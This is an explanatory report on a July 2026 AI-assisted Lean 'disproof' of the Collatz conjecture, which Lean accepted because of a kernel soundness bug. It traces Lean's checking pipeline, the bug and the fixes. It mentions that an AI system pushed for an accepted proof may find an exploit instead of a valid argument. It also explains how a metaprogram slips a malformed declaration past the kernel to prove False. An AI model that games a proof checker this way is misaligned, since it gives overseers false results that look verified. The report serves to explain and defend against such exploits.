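# Ramana Kumar's AI-Assisted Lean "Disproof" of the Collatz Conjecture (July 2026)

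## What did Ramana Kumar post, and what does it mean for Lean to accept a proof?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a researcher in formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what it should), published a GitHub repository named xrchz/CollatzLean. It contained an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers that had been unsolved for nearly a century. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written program that rechecks proofs exported from Lean. But the proof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) traced its acceptance to a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final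 decision on whether a proof is valid. The repository therefore doesn't show whether the conjecture is true or false.

Kumar knew this kind of software well. He moved from Australia to Cambridge in 2011 for a PhD in computer science. In his Gates Cambridge scholarship profile, *Ramana Kumar*, he described his field, mechanised logic, as formalising mathematics with computers and building logical models of computer systems, usually to make them safer or more secure. The bibliography page *Ramana Kumar* lists a 2018 paper on reducing the amount of code people must trust when verifying software, and work on AI safety, including a 2019 paper on modelling safety frameworks with causal diagrams.

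Candle, a proof assistant that Kumar built with colleagues and that his company now uses, is the work that bears most directly on the episode. It is a clone of HOL Light, an older proof assistant that uses higher-order logic, a different logic from Lean's. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) describes a proof, carried out in a third proof assistant, HOL4, that every fact the running machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. CakeML's project page, *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, traces the work back to a 2013 paper that Kumar co-wrote, so he had spent more than a decade on how to trust the program that checks the proofs. Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, wrote about the false disproof five days after it appeared. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he recommended HOL Light or HOL4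 to readers whose main concern is soundness, and in a footnote he called Candle "the ultimate".

### The Collatz rule

The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. The same rule then applies to each result. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, then 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, and the full sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. After 1, the sequence repeats 4, 2, 1 forever, so people stop counting there. Even small starting numbers can rise a good deal before they reach 1. For example, 7 climbs to 52 and takes sixteen steps to reach 1.

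The Collatz conjecture is the claim that every positive integer reaches 1 in this way. Refuting it would require proving that at least one number never does, because its sequence either enters another loop or grows without limit. Paulson noted that nobody has found such a number despite extensive testing. He also noted that language models had lately become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, so an AI-assisted refutation was not absurd on its face.

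A machine-checked proof would ordinarily have carried a lot of weight because of how thoroughly it is checked. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls a proof formal when someone has checked it exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, which people transcribed by hand. It took about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. AI systems now do this work far faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had generated in 11 days. No one is going to read all of that, so anyone who believes such a proof is relying on the software that accepted it, and it matters a great deal what that acceptance consists of.

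### From source file to verdict

A Lean source file contains a statement and a proof. Mathematicians tend to group the two under the word "theorem", but Lean treats them separately. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on mathematicians' use of Lean, illustrates the difference with a botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean compiles the statement without error. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no correct checker will pass a proof of it. Human readers have to judge whether a formal statement means what its author intends. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written, which in Kumar's file was that some positive integer never reaches 1.

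Lean checks proofs using type theory, its underlying logical system. Every object in Lean has a type, much as values do in ordinary programming languages. For example, 7 has the type "natural number". A proposition is also a type, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean therefore checks that an expression, called a term, has the proposition as its type. A computer can do this mechanically, one piece at a time.

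The term for any serious theorem is enormous, and hardly anyone writes one by hand. Users write something shorter and more readable, often a series of commands called tactics, each of which makes Lean try a certain kind of argument. Lean's elaborator, or frontend, runs those commands, works out whatever the user left implicit, and produces the full term. It then passes the term to the kernel, which checks it again from scratch. If every piece has the right type, Lean adds the theorem to the results that later proofs can use.

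The kernel also checks definitions. A user can define a new data type by listing the ways to construct its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel has to check these declarations as carefully as proofs, because a badly formed type can make the whole logic contradictory. Lean accepted Kumar's proof because the kernel failed to check a declaration of this kind completely.

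When Lean accepts a proof, the usual editor shows two blue check marks beside the theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, they mean that the elaborator has made sense of the statement and that the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. However, Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is useful during a long project, and a theorem can still get both check marks if it depends on another theorem whose proof is just `sorry`.

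A second check closes the loophole. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every unproved assumption on which the theorem rests, directly or at any remove. A `sorry` appears in the list as an axiom called `sorryAx`. A sound result should show at most three names, all of them standard parts of Lean's logic:

- `propext`, by which two propositions that imply each other are equal;
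- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any type known to have one;
- `Quot.sound`, which makes related elements equal once a user has grouped them into classes.

Any other name in the axiom list means that the theorem depends on a further assumption. De Moura describes Kumar's file as free of `sorry`, so searching it for an admitted gap would have found none. The axiom list doesn't protect against a faulty kernel either, because it records what a proof assumes, and a proof that is accepted because the kernel lacks a check need not assume anything extra.

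### Why only the kernel has to be right

The elaborator is large and changeable, and anyone can extend it. The main mathematical library, Mathlib, has over 700 contributors, many of whom write their own tactics. Some of that code will contain mistakes, but a faulty tactic produces a faulty term, which the kernel rejects, so no false theorem gets in. The same reasoning applies to proofs by AI systems, however strange their methods. According to Lean's manual, one of the project's original aims when it began at Microsoft Research in 2013 was a logical kernel small enough for other people to implement independently.

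Lean's reliability therefore depends entirely on its kernel. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms, and the standard way to demonstrate one is to produce a proof of False. In Lean, False is the proposition that is never true. As a type it has no members, so a correct kernel can never accept a proof of it unless the axioms are contradictory. Logicians care about False because every other proposition follows from it in a single step. Someone who can get a proof of False past the kernel can also get it to accept a proof of any other statement, such as 1 = 2. Kumar could have used the same flaw to "prove" the Collatz conjecture instead of disproving it.

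A soundness bug can come from a contradiction in the logic itself or from a programming error in the software that implements it. A contradiction would undermine everything proved in the logic, but there is fairly good reason to think Lean's logic is consistent. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional strong axioms. De Moura classed the July bug as a programming error. It can therefore be fixed by repairing the code, though the repair doesn't help a reader who had already believed a false theorem.

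Lean's elaborator normally checks declarations too, but Kumar's proof got a malformed one to the kernel by using a metaprogram, which is Lean code that builds terms or declarations itself and can hand them to the kernel without the elaborator's usual checks. Using a metaprogram is not suspicious in itself, since tactics and much of what makes Lean pleasant to use are metaprograms. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* is a wager on the forum LessWrong between two formal-methods practitioners who sign as Max and Thomas. In it, Thomas, drawing on his work as a Lean metaprogrammer, writes that a metaprogram can, among other things, replace the syntax for stating a theorem, so that the source code no longer means what it appears to mean, and read and write files on the user's computer while Lean is checking a proof.

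De Moura thinks that restricting Lean's metaprograms would miss the point, because the elaborator is untrusted by design. An attacker who found it blocked could bypass it by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. On this view, the elaborator's refusal to build a bad term is a convenience for honest users, and the kernel has to reject the term by itself. This design seems right, but it also means that if the kernel is missing a single check, nothing after it will catch the error unless the user checks the proof with a second program.

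### Checking a proof whose author may cheat

Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are deliberately written to exploit the system. In the manual, they place unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This classification does not imply bad intent, since an AI system pushed to produce an accepted proof may find an exploit as readily as a valid argument, and the person running it may not notice which it has found.

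The check marks and the axiom list aren't enough to rule out a malicious proof. The tool `lean4checker` reads the compiled proofs from disk and runs them through the kernel again, which catches metaprograms that add a theorem to Lean's records without any check. Its result is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the compiled files or the meaning of the statement.

The developers recommend Comparator for the hardest cases. They built it to support a series of competitions for mathematical AI, where entrants have an incentive to fool the judge. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in a trusted file, the Challenge, with `sorry` where the proof should go. The other party supplies a second file, the Solution, containing the same statement with a proof. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool builds both files inside a sandbox, so that code in the Solution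 cannot touch the rest of the machine, and exports the results as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that every definition used in the statement is identical in both exports. It then looks for axioms outside an approved list, and finally replays the Solution's proofs in the kernel.

This procedure defeats many tricks. A metaprogram that changes the meaning of the word "theorem" achieves nothing, because Comparator checks only the exported terms. Patrick Hulin had also found a kernel bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lean's developers fixed on 22 July, three days before Kumar's posting. According to the notes to version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026), the bug worked only if the malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the bug was harmless here.

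Kumar's bug was worse because it lay in how the kernel treated a declaration, and declarations pass through the export intact. According to the notes for version 4.32.2 of Lean (2026), which fixed the bug on 28 July, an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran Comparator. This is consistent with Comparator's documentation, which lists the kernel's correctness as an assumption.

Adding an external checker, a separately written program that reads the exported proof and applies the rules of Lean's logic independently, weakens that assumption. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust; the official kernel is written in C++. With nanoda switched on, Comparator requires only that at least one of the two be correct. The sample configuration in the Lean documentation leaves nanoda off.

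The argument for a second checker is that two programmers working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a false proof that passes one program should fail the other. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers presented disagreement between kernels as a way to expose bugs that neither would catch alone. They also maintain the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench that runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs and ranks accepting an invalid proof as the most serious failure. A second checker reduces the chance of accepting a false proof, but a proof can still pass both programs by exploiting a different mistake in each, as Kumar's did.

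Lean's tools have changed since July. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, from version 4.35.0, Lean comes with four additional kernels, including nanoda, and that the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with all of them. One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a similar aim to Candle. Anthropic's Claude wrote it in Lean, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of False as long as set theory is consistent. This guarantee doesn't extend to the machine code, as Candle's does. Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which may have bugs, so the developers also translated it into Rust to let users run the same checking algorithm through a different compiler.

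## What exactly did the theorem say, and why did it name no number?

The theorem in Kumar's repository was the negation of the Collatz conjecture. To write both in symbols, let C(n) be the result of applying the Collatz rule once to n, and let Cᵐ(n) be the result of applying it m times. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the conjecture is

∀ n > 0, ∃ m, Cᵐ(n) = 1

and its negation is

∃ n > 0, ∀ m, Cᵐ(n) ≠ 1.

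The conjecture lets the number of steps, m, depend on the starting number, n. Disproving it requires a positive n that does not reach 1 for any m.

The Lean versions look much the same. Google DeepMind's *Collatz conjecture*, part of a collection of open problems stated in Lean, gives the first statement below. The second illustrates how its negation looks in the same style, though Kumar's wording may differ.

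```lean
theorem CollatzConjecture (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 0) :
    ∃ m : ℕ, collatzStep^[m] n = 1

theorem collatz_negation :
    ∃ n : ℕ, n > 0 ∧ ∀ m : ℕ, collatzStep^[m] n ≠ 1
```

The condition `n > 0` matters because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and half of 0 is 0, so a sequence that starts there never reaches 1. People do forget this. Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked a Lean forum about a 140-line file whose author claimed to have proved the conjecture. Six minutes later another user, Aaron Liu, replied that the claim was "definitely false", since the author had not excluded zero. (The file also turned out to have 32 errors once readers had repaired its imports.)

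In a disproof, leaving out `n > 0` would instead make the theorem trivially true, with 0 as the counterexample, and a sound kernel would accept it. That condition is therefore the first thing to check in any Lean disproof of Collatz. Kumar's theorem was about a positive integer, so it didn't have this fault.

### What a counterexample would look like

A sequence that never reaches 1 must either enter a loop or diverge, meaning that it grows without bound. If any value repeats, the sequence follows the same loop from then on, because each term depends only on the one before it. If no value repeats, the sequence can visit each number below any given limit at most once, so it must eventually stay above that limit, though it may dip along the way.

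Extra loops are conceivable because the same rule has some among the negative numbers, where −5 leads to −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5. The only known loop among the positive numbers is 4, 2, 1. *Collatz Map Basics*, a set of notes that links its results to Lean code, gives a short proof that a loop through any number above 4 would refute the conjecture. If such a number ever reached 1, its sequence would repeat 4, 2, 1 forever and never return to the starting number.

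A loop would be a very convincing disproof, because a computer could follow it once and confirm that it returned to the starting number. But the loop would have to be long. Suppose it contains a halvings and b triplings. These must cancel out, apart from the small contribution of the added 1s, so 2ᵃ must be very slightly larger than 3ᵇ. For numbers as large as those that remain unchecked, the added 1s contribute almost nothing, so a/b must agree with log₂3 (about 1.585) to more than twenty decimal places, which is impossible for a loop of fewer than billions of steps.

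Naming the starting number of a divergent sequence would not prove that the sequence diverges. Suppose someone named a 30-digit number and a computer ran its sequence for a year, with the terms getting larger and larger. The sequence might still come down in the second year, just as 27 climbs as high as 9,232 before it falls to 1. A finite list of steps can show that a number reaches 1, but showing that a sequence keeps growing forever takes a proof that covers every m. Readers would have to check that proof as carefully as if it had named no number.

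Any counterexample must also be large. David Barina, a computer scientist in Brno, runs a search for one across many processors. As he reported in *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem* on 7 November 2026, every positive integer below 2075 × 2⁶⁰ (about 2.39 × 10²¹) reaches 1, so a counterexample has at least 22 digits. A modern graphics processor checks a block of 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion, in five seconds on average.

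The search can go this fast because the program stops following a sequence once it falls below its starting point, where every number has already been checked. *Numerical verification of the Collatz Conjecture* (Elsenhans, 2026) describes a further shortcut. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so the next halving can count as part of the same step. With steps counted this way, the first k depend only on the last k binary digits of the starting number, so a program can rule out whole classes of numbers that share those digits. With k = 40, only about 6.4 billion of the trillion or so classes need to be checked individually.

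The combined steps also suggest why divergence would be surprising. About half of them divide the number by 2 and the other half multiply it by roughly 3/2, so two steps multiply it by about 3/4 on average. Elsenhans tested this model on 400 numbers of a billion digits each. They all reached 1, after an average of about 16 billion steps, as the model predicts. This is decent evidence about typical numbers but much weaker evidence that there are no exceptions, and even one exception would make the conjecture false.

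### Proving that a number exists without finding it

A valid disproof wouldn't have had to name a number either. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without producing it. A standard example is the proof that there are irrational numbers (numbers that can't be written as fractions of whole numbers) a and b for which aᵇ is rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, then it can serve as a, with b = √2, because raising it to the power √2 gives exactly 2. One of these two pairs must work, but the proof doesn't establish which.

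A disproof of Collatz could similarly assume that every positive integer reaches 1, derive a contradiction, and conclude that some positive integer does not. The last step is valid in classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, in which every statement is either true or false. Constructive mathematicians reject that step and require a proof to provide the number.

The direct way to prove "there is an n with this property" in Lean is to supply a number and a proof that it has the property. Lean also allows classical reasoning, normally through the standard axiom `Classical.choice`, which provides an element without a method of calculating it. The number supplied can then be an expression that Lean cannot turn into digits.

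The missing number left readers with nothing they could test for themselves, but it was not a sign that something was wrong with Kumar's theorem.

### How False proves both answers

The actual reason that no number was forthcoming has nothing to do with classical logic. The Lean Kernel Arena now includes a test based on Kumar's repository, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. According to its description, the malformed declaration that slipped past the kernel can yield a proof of False without any axioms. The test calls this proof `boom`. If `Collatz` stands for the conjecture and `¬` for "not", two lines are then enough to prove the conjecture and its negation:

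```lean
theorem collatz_true  : Collatz   := False.elim boom
theorem collatz_false : ¬ Collatz := False.elim boom
```

The rule `False.elim` turns a proof of False into a proof of any proposition. This follows from how Lean treats functions. To define a function on a type, you have to say what it does with each member of the type. False has no members, so you can define a function from False to any proposition without specifying anything. In a sound system this is harmless because nobody can supply the function with an input. Once the kernel has accepted `boom`, the function has an input, and every proposition has a proof.

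Neither line depends on how the Collatz rule behaves. The same proof would work if 3n + 1 were replaced with 5n + 1, or if the whole conjecture were replaced with a statement about prime numbers, so Lean's acceptance of the disproof is not evidence for or against the Collatz conjecture.

The same trick could have been used to prove a claim about a specific number. From `boom`, Lean would accept a theorem that 6 never reaches 1, which anyone could refute by hand in eight steps. The claim that some unnamed number never reaches 1 is much harder to refute this way, because nobody can check every number. The negation of the conjecture has this form whoever writes it, so it would be wrong to call the lack of a specific number cunning on Kumar's part.

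### The counterexample that fitted in a post

An AI-assisted disproof of Collatz seemed possible that week partly because another famous conjecture had just been disproved. On 20 July, five days before Kumar's posting, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Alpöge found the counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and several independent mathematicians have verified it.

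The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939, is about functions that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or squashes space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always move the points back. Alpöge's function sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

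- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that its determinant is −2 everywhere, which a student who knows calculus can confirm by working through the algebra. To show that no function can reverse it, it is enough to find two points that it sends to the same place. The points (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both go to (0, 2, 0). For the first point, xy = −1, so 1 + xy = 0 and the first coordinate is 0; the second is −1 + 3 = 2, and the third is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. For the second point, x = 0, and the coordinates are −16 + 16 = 0, then 2, then 0. This refutes the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case remained open.

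Readers could check this from the post alone, without trusting Lean, Anthropic or Alpöge. Kumar's repository contained no comparable object, so its claim depended on the reliability of the checkers that had passed it.

The comparison was also weaker evidence for a Collatz counterexample than it may have seemed at the time. Monash Lens says the Jacobian problem was hard because there were an enormous number of possible functions, and a short, simple one had gone unnoticed among them. For Collatz, computers had already ruled out every small number, and any loop among the rest would be billions of steps long. A real disproof would more likely have been a long argument, the kind people most need a proof checker for.

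### Where the conjecture stands

The Collatz conjecture was still open in early December 2026. In *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, a newspaper column of 26 November, Evans (2026) presented it as easy to state and hard to prove. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on mathematics, also lists the full conjecture as open, alongside several new partial results.

Most of the known results concern almost all numbers, meaning a share that approaches 100% as the range grows. In the talk, Elsenhans credits Riho Terras with proving in 1976 that almost all starting numbers eventually fall below where they began, and Terence Tao with proving in 2022 that almost all fall below their own logarithm. In July 2026, Elsenhans still listed as open whether the numbers that reach 1 make up a positive fraction of all positive integers. Lech Mazur proved in September that they do, in a paper on ProofAtlas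 with a Lean-checked proof. For some fixed c greater than 0 and every sufficiently large X, at least cX of the positive integers n below X reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. This does not rule out a counterexample, or even infinitely many.

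## How did Lean's kernel come to accept it?

The proof of False behind Kumar's theorem relied on a data type that the kernel should have rejected. It was a nested inductive type, meaning its definition mentions the new type inside another type. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form before checking it. In Kumar's case, the rewriting dropped a nonsensical expression that the kernel had not checked.

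### Inductive types

Inductive types are the data types that users define by listing constructors, the ways of making their members. Natural numbers and lists look like this:

```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat

inductive List (α : Type) where
  | nil  : List α
  | cons : α → List α → List α
```

The numeral 2 is short for `succ (succ zero)`, as *Notes on Lean* explains. A list is either empty (`nil`) or the result of putting an element in front of another list (`cons`). A constructor's inputs are called its fields, so `succ` has one field and `cons` has two. The `α` after `List` is a parameter that sets the type of the elements, so `List Nat` is the type of lists of natural numbers.

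The kernel generates a recursor from each declaration. A recursor is a rule for defining functions on the type and proving things about all its members. For the natural numbers, this rule is ordinary induction. If a statement is true of 0, and true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every natural number. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) contrasts this design with that of Coq, a similar proof assistant whose core language has pattern matching and recursion built in. Lean's core language is simpler, but generating recursors is more complicated, and the kernel must generate them only for well-formed declarations.

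A standard example shows how much damage a bad declaration can do:

```lean
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

The only constructor, `mk`, takes a function that turns any member of `Bad` into a proof of False. Suppose the kernel allowed this. Any member x of `Bad` must have come from `mk`, so it contains such a function, and applying that function to x gives a proof of False. This argument is itself a function from `Bad` to False, which we can call g. Then `mk g` is a member of `Bad`, and applying g to it gives a proof of False with no assumptions. The kernel prevents this with a positivity check, which rejects a constructor if one of its fields is a function that takes the new type as input.

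### How the kernel handles nesting

A tree whose nodes can have any number of branches is a simple nested type:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A node holds a list of smaller trees, so `node []` is a single leaf and `node [node [], node []]` is a root with two leaves. The new type `Tree` appears inside `List`, which makes the recursor for `Tree` harder to generate. Induction on trees has to reach the smaller trees inside the list, but the recursor for `List` has no rule for trees.

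The kernel solves this by making a temporary copy of the list type, called an auxiliary type, in which every element is a tree. It then checks this pair of definitions instead of the original:

```lean
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node : TreeList → Tree
inductive TreeList where
  | nil  : TreeList
  | cons : (head : Tree) → (tail : TreeList) → TreeList
end
```

The procedure has four steps:

1. The kernel finds `List Tree` in the constructor and creates the auxiliary type `TreeList`.
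2. It replaces `List Tree` with `TreeList` in the type of `node`.
3. It checks the two types together and generates their recursors. Each type now mentions the other directly, so there is no nesting left.
4. It writes `List Tree` back wherever `TreeList` appears in the results.

Users normally see only the final version. In *nested inductives in the kernel*, Joachim Breitner (2024) described working this out from the source code; he had thought Lean's frontend did the rewriting. He now works for the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and reviewed the repair to this code in July 2026.

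The auxiliary type sometimes appears in error messages. Baskakov (2024), in *argument has type _nested*, asked about a type whose constructor took a list of named entries and a proof that no name occurred twice. Lean's error message gave the list's type as `_nested.List_1`, a name that appeared nowhere in the code. The kernel had already replaced the list with its auxiliary copy, and the function that extracted the names worked only on real lists.

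In Lean 3, other code translated nested types into simpler ones before the kernel received them. According to Carneiro, this was slow and did not cover every case, so Lean 4 moved the translation into the kernel. He also notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4's kernel added built-in support for large-number arithmetic, nested types and projections (terms that extract a field from a structure), and these changes introduced some soundness bugs. Kumar's file used nested types and projections.

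### The argument that disappeared

For the tree, the rewriting loses nothing. The argument to `List` was `Tree`, and `Tree` turns up again as a field of `cons` in the auxiliary type, where the kernel checks it. But this only works for parameters that appear in some field. A phantom parameter is one that appears in none, like `b` in this small type:

```lean
inductive L (α : Type) (b : Bool) where
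  | empty : L α b
  | one   : α → L α b
```

A member of `L α b` is either empty or holds one value of type `α`. The parameter `b` must be true or false, but no constructor has a field that uses it. `L Nat true` and `L Nat false` therefore have the same structure, but Lean treats them as different types. Programmers use phantom parameters like this to keep lengths in metres apart from lengths in feet, for example.

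Now suppose a new type `E`, which has a parameter `w` of some type `W`, uses `L` in its constructor:

```lean
inductive E (w : W) where
  | mk : L (E w) b → E w
```

Here `b` stands for whatever expression the author puts in that position. The kernel finds the nested application `L (E w) b`, creates an auxiliary type `Laux`, and checks these constructors:

```lean
mk    : Laux w → E w
empty : Laux w
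one   : E w → Laux w
```

The argument `E w` is still in the field of `one`, but `b` is gone because the constructors of `L` never used it, which left nowhere to copy it. According to a comment in the kernel's source, which Breitner quotes, the auxiliary type takes the parameters of the declaration being checked, in this case `w`, in place of the original type's arguments.

Suppose the declaration had the text `"cat"` in place of `b`. The expression `L (E w) "cat"` would be meaningless, because `"cat"` is not a truth value. But the auxiliary type would be the same as with `b`, and it would pass every check. The kernel would then use its record of what it had replaced to write `L (E w) "cat"` back into the type of `mk`, and accept the declaration.

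The kernel accepted the disproof because of bug #14576. Its checks were correct, but it ran them on a rewritten declaration that no longer contained the faulty part. In Kumar's file, that part was a malformed projection, which applied the projection of one structure to a value of an unrelated one. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, adds that the file padded two expressions until their hashes (short numerical fingerprints) matched. This defeated the kernel's caching but did not cause the flaw.

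### How one bad term leads to False

`b` can do harm even though no constructor uses it, because the kernel writes it back into the type of `mk` in the last step of the procedure. That type is then part of an accepted declaration, and the kernel treats accepted declarations as well formed from then on.

Much of the kernel's code depends on this. According to Carneiro, the function that works out an expression's type has a quick mode that skips the checks, and its answer in this mode is reliable only if the expression was already well typed. Similarly, the function that simplifies expressions guarantees that the result equals the original only if the original was well typed. These conditions are reasonable, since rechecking every expression each time it came up would be very slow, but they mean that a single ill-typed expression in an accepted declaration can produce wrong answers elsewhere.

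A wrong answer about types is especially dangerous because the kernel accepts a member of one type as a member of another if the two types are equal by computation. For example, 2 + 2 computes to 4, so the kernel accepts a proof of 4 = 4 as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. If it mistakenly treats a type that has members as equal to False, it will accept any of those members as a proof of False.

VulnCheck classifies the result as type confusion, a security flaw in which a program treats one kind of data as another. This might crash ordinary software or let an attacker corrupt its memory, but in a proof checker it can produce a proof of any statement.

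A later exploit of a different kernel bug shows the final step in a simple form. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI generated it with the company's internal models. As Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* explains, the exploit made the checker treat an object built from `Unit`, a type with exactly one member, as identical to an object built from `Empty`, a type with none. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, could then take a value of one type and return it as a value of the other, which gave `Empty` a member. Kumar's proof worked differently, but it also relied on the kernel accepting a value under the wrong type.

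### Why ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug

Typing `L (E w) "cat"` into a Lean file would produce an error, because `"cat"` is text and `L` requires a truth value there. The elaborator checks each argument as it builds the term, before the kernel does any rewriting. The bug therefore posed no danger to people writing their own proofs in the usual way.

It also helps explain how the bug could go unnoticed. Tests written as ordinary Lean files would never have sent the kernel a bad argument in this position, because the elaborator would have rejected it first. Carneiro had warned that soundness bugs tend to occur in areas that lack tests because the developer never considered the error condition.

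A metaprogram can skip the elaborator's checks because Lean represents expressions as ordinary data. A function application is a node that can join any two expressions. A metaprogram can join `L (E w)` to `"cat"` as easily as to `true`, then pass the whole declaration to the kernel with `addDecl`.

According to VulnCheck, Kumar's file added the declaration through the normal `addDecl` route with kernel checking at its maximum, and contained no unsafe type conversions or altered compiled files. `lean4checker` would have caught a declaration added with no check at all, but replaying this one would only have run the same incomplete check again.

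*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in algebra, replayed its results with `lean4checker` and with lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. This was more checking than most projects do, but it would not have protected the project from this bug, because `lean4checker` uses the official kernel and lean4lean had the same flaw.

An attacker still has to get the victim to run the metaprogram, and VulnCheck's examples are building a malicious project and importing a malicious library. VulnCheck rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.8, which seems fair for a typical user. The flaw was much more serious for someone who uses Lean to judge proofs from strangers or from AI systems, because that involves running other people's code.

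### An implementation bug or a hole in the theory

De Moura called the flaw "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". With a hole in the theory, even a checker that followed Lean's rules exactly would have been unsafe. But those rules require every argument to have the type the function expects, even for a phantom parameter. `L (E w) "cat"` breaks that rule, and so did the expression in Kumar's file. The kernel left out the check in one place, while the external checker nanoda, which implements the same rules, did check the arguments there.

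De Moura's verdict on this bug is convincing, but it does not establish that the rules for nested types are sound. Carneiro wrote in 2024 that his earlier consistency proof for Lean 3 no longer applied directly, partly because nested types had changed the theory. His checker, lean4lean, could fully process nested types, but he had done little work on the theory of what a nested type declaration should generate. In August 2026, De Moura acknowledged that lean4lean's consistency proof still did not cover inductive types.

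The evidence is now much stronger. In October, de Moura reported that Con-leche, the kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent, accepts all of Mathlib. So if set theory is consistent, at least one set of rules is both consistent and broad enough for Mathlib.

### The repairs

The main fix, #14577, makes the kernel type-check the arguments to phantom parameters. In the example above, the kernel would find that `"cat"` does not have type `Bool` and reject the declaration.

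While the developers were discussing the fix, Arthur Adjedj raised a related case that it did not cover. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* preserves the example. It uses a simpler `L` that has one parameter, a type, and stores nothing of that type:

```lean
E.mk : (w : W) → L (E ⟨false⟩) → E w
```

`⟨false⟩` is a valid member of `W`, so type-checking it finds no error. But the definition should use `E w` with the same `w` throughout, and the nested part uses `E ⟨false⟩` instead. The kernel relies on the parameters staying fixed when it builds its auxiliary type. It already enforced that rule for types without nesting, but here the invalid argument disappeared along with the phantom parameter.

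Nobody has derived False from this example. Since `L` stores no member of `E ⟨false⟩`, each `E w` is equivalent to `Unit`, which is harmless. If `L` did store one, the kernel's positivity check would reject the definition. The Arena lets checkers either accept or reject the declaration, because experts have not settled whether it should count as valid. It is less clear here than with Kumar's bug whether the problem is a programming error or an open question about the rules.

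Lean's developers chose to reject such declarations anyway. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the follow-up fix, #14582, requires the new type to appear only with the declaration's own parameters, even where simplification would remove a wrong argument. The notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) add that the frontend already enforced this rule, so the change affects only declarations that a metaprogram sends directly to the kernel.

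De Moura reported that Selsam also searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found other mistakes, all of which Lean's developers fixed. One was in the handling of nested types. The auxiliary types have internal names beginning with `_nested`, like the one in Baskakov's error message, and a metaprogram could declare something with a clashing name. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) class this as another soundness bug, but one that did not affect users of Comparator. The kernel now rejects such names.

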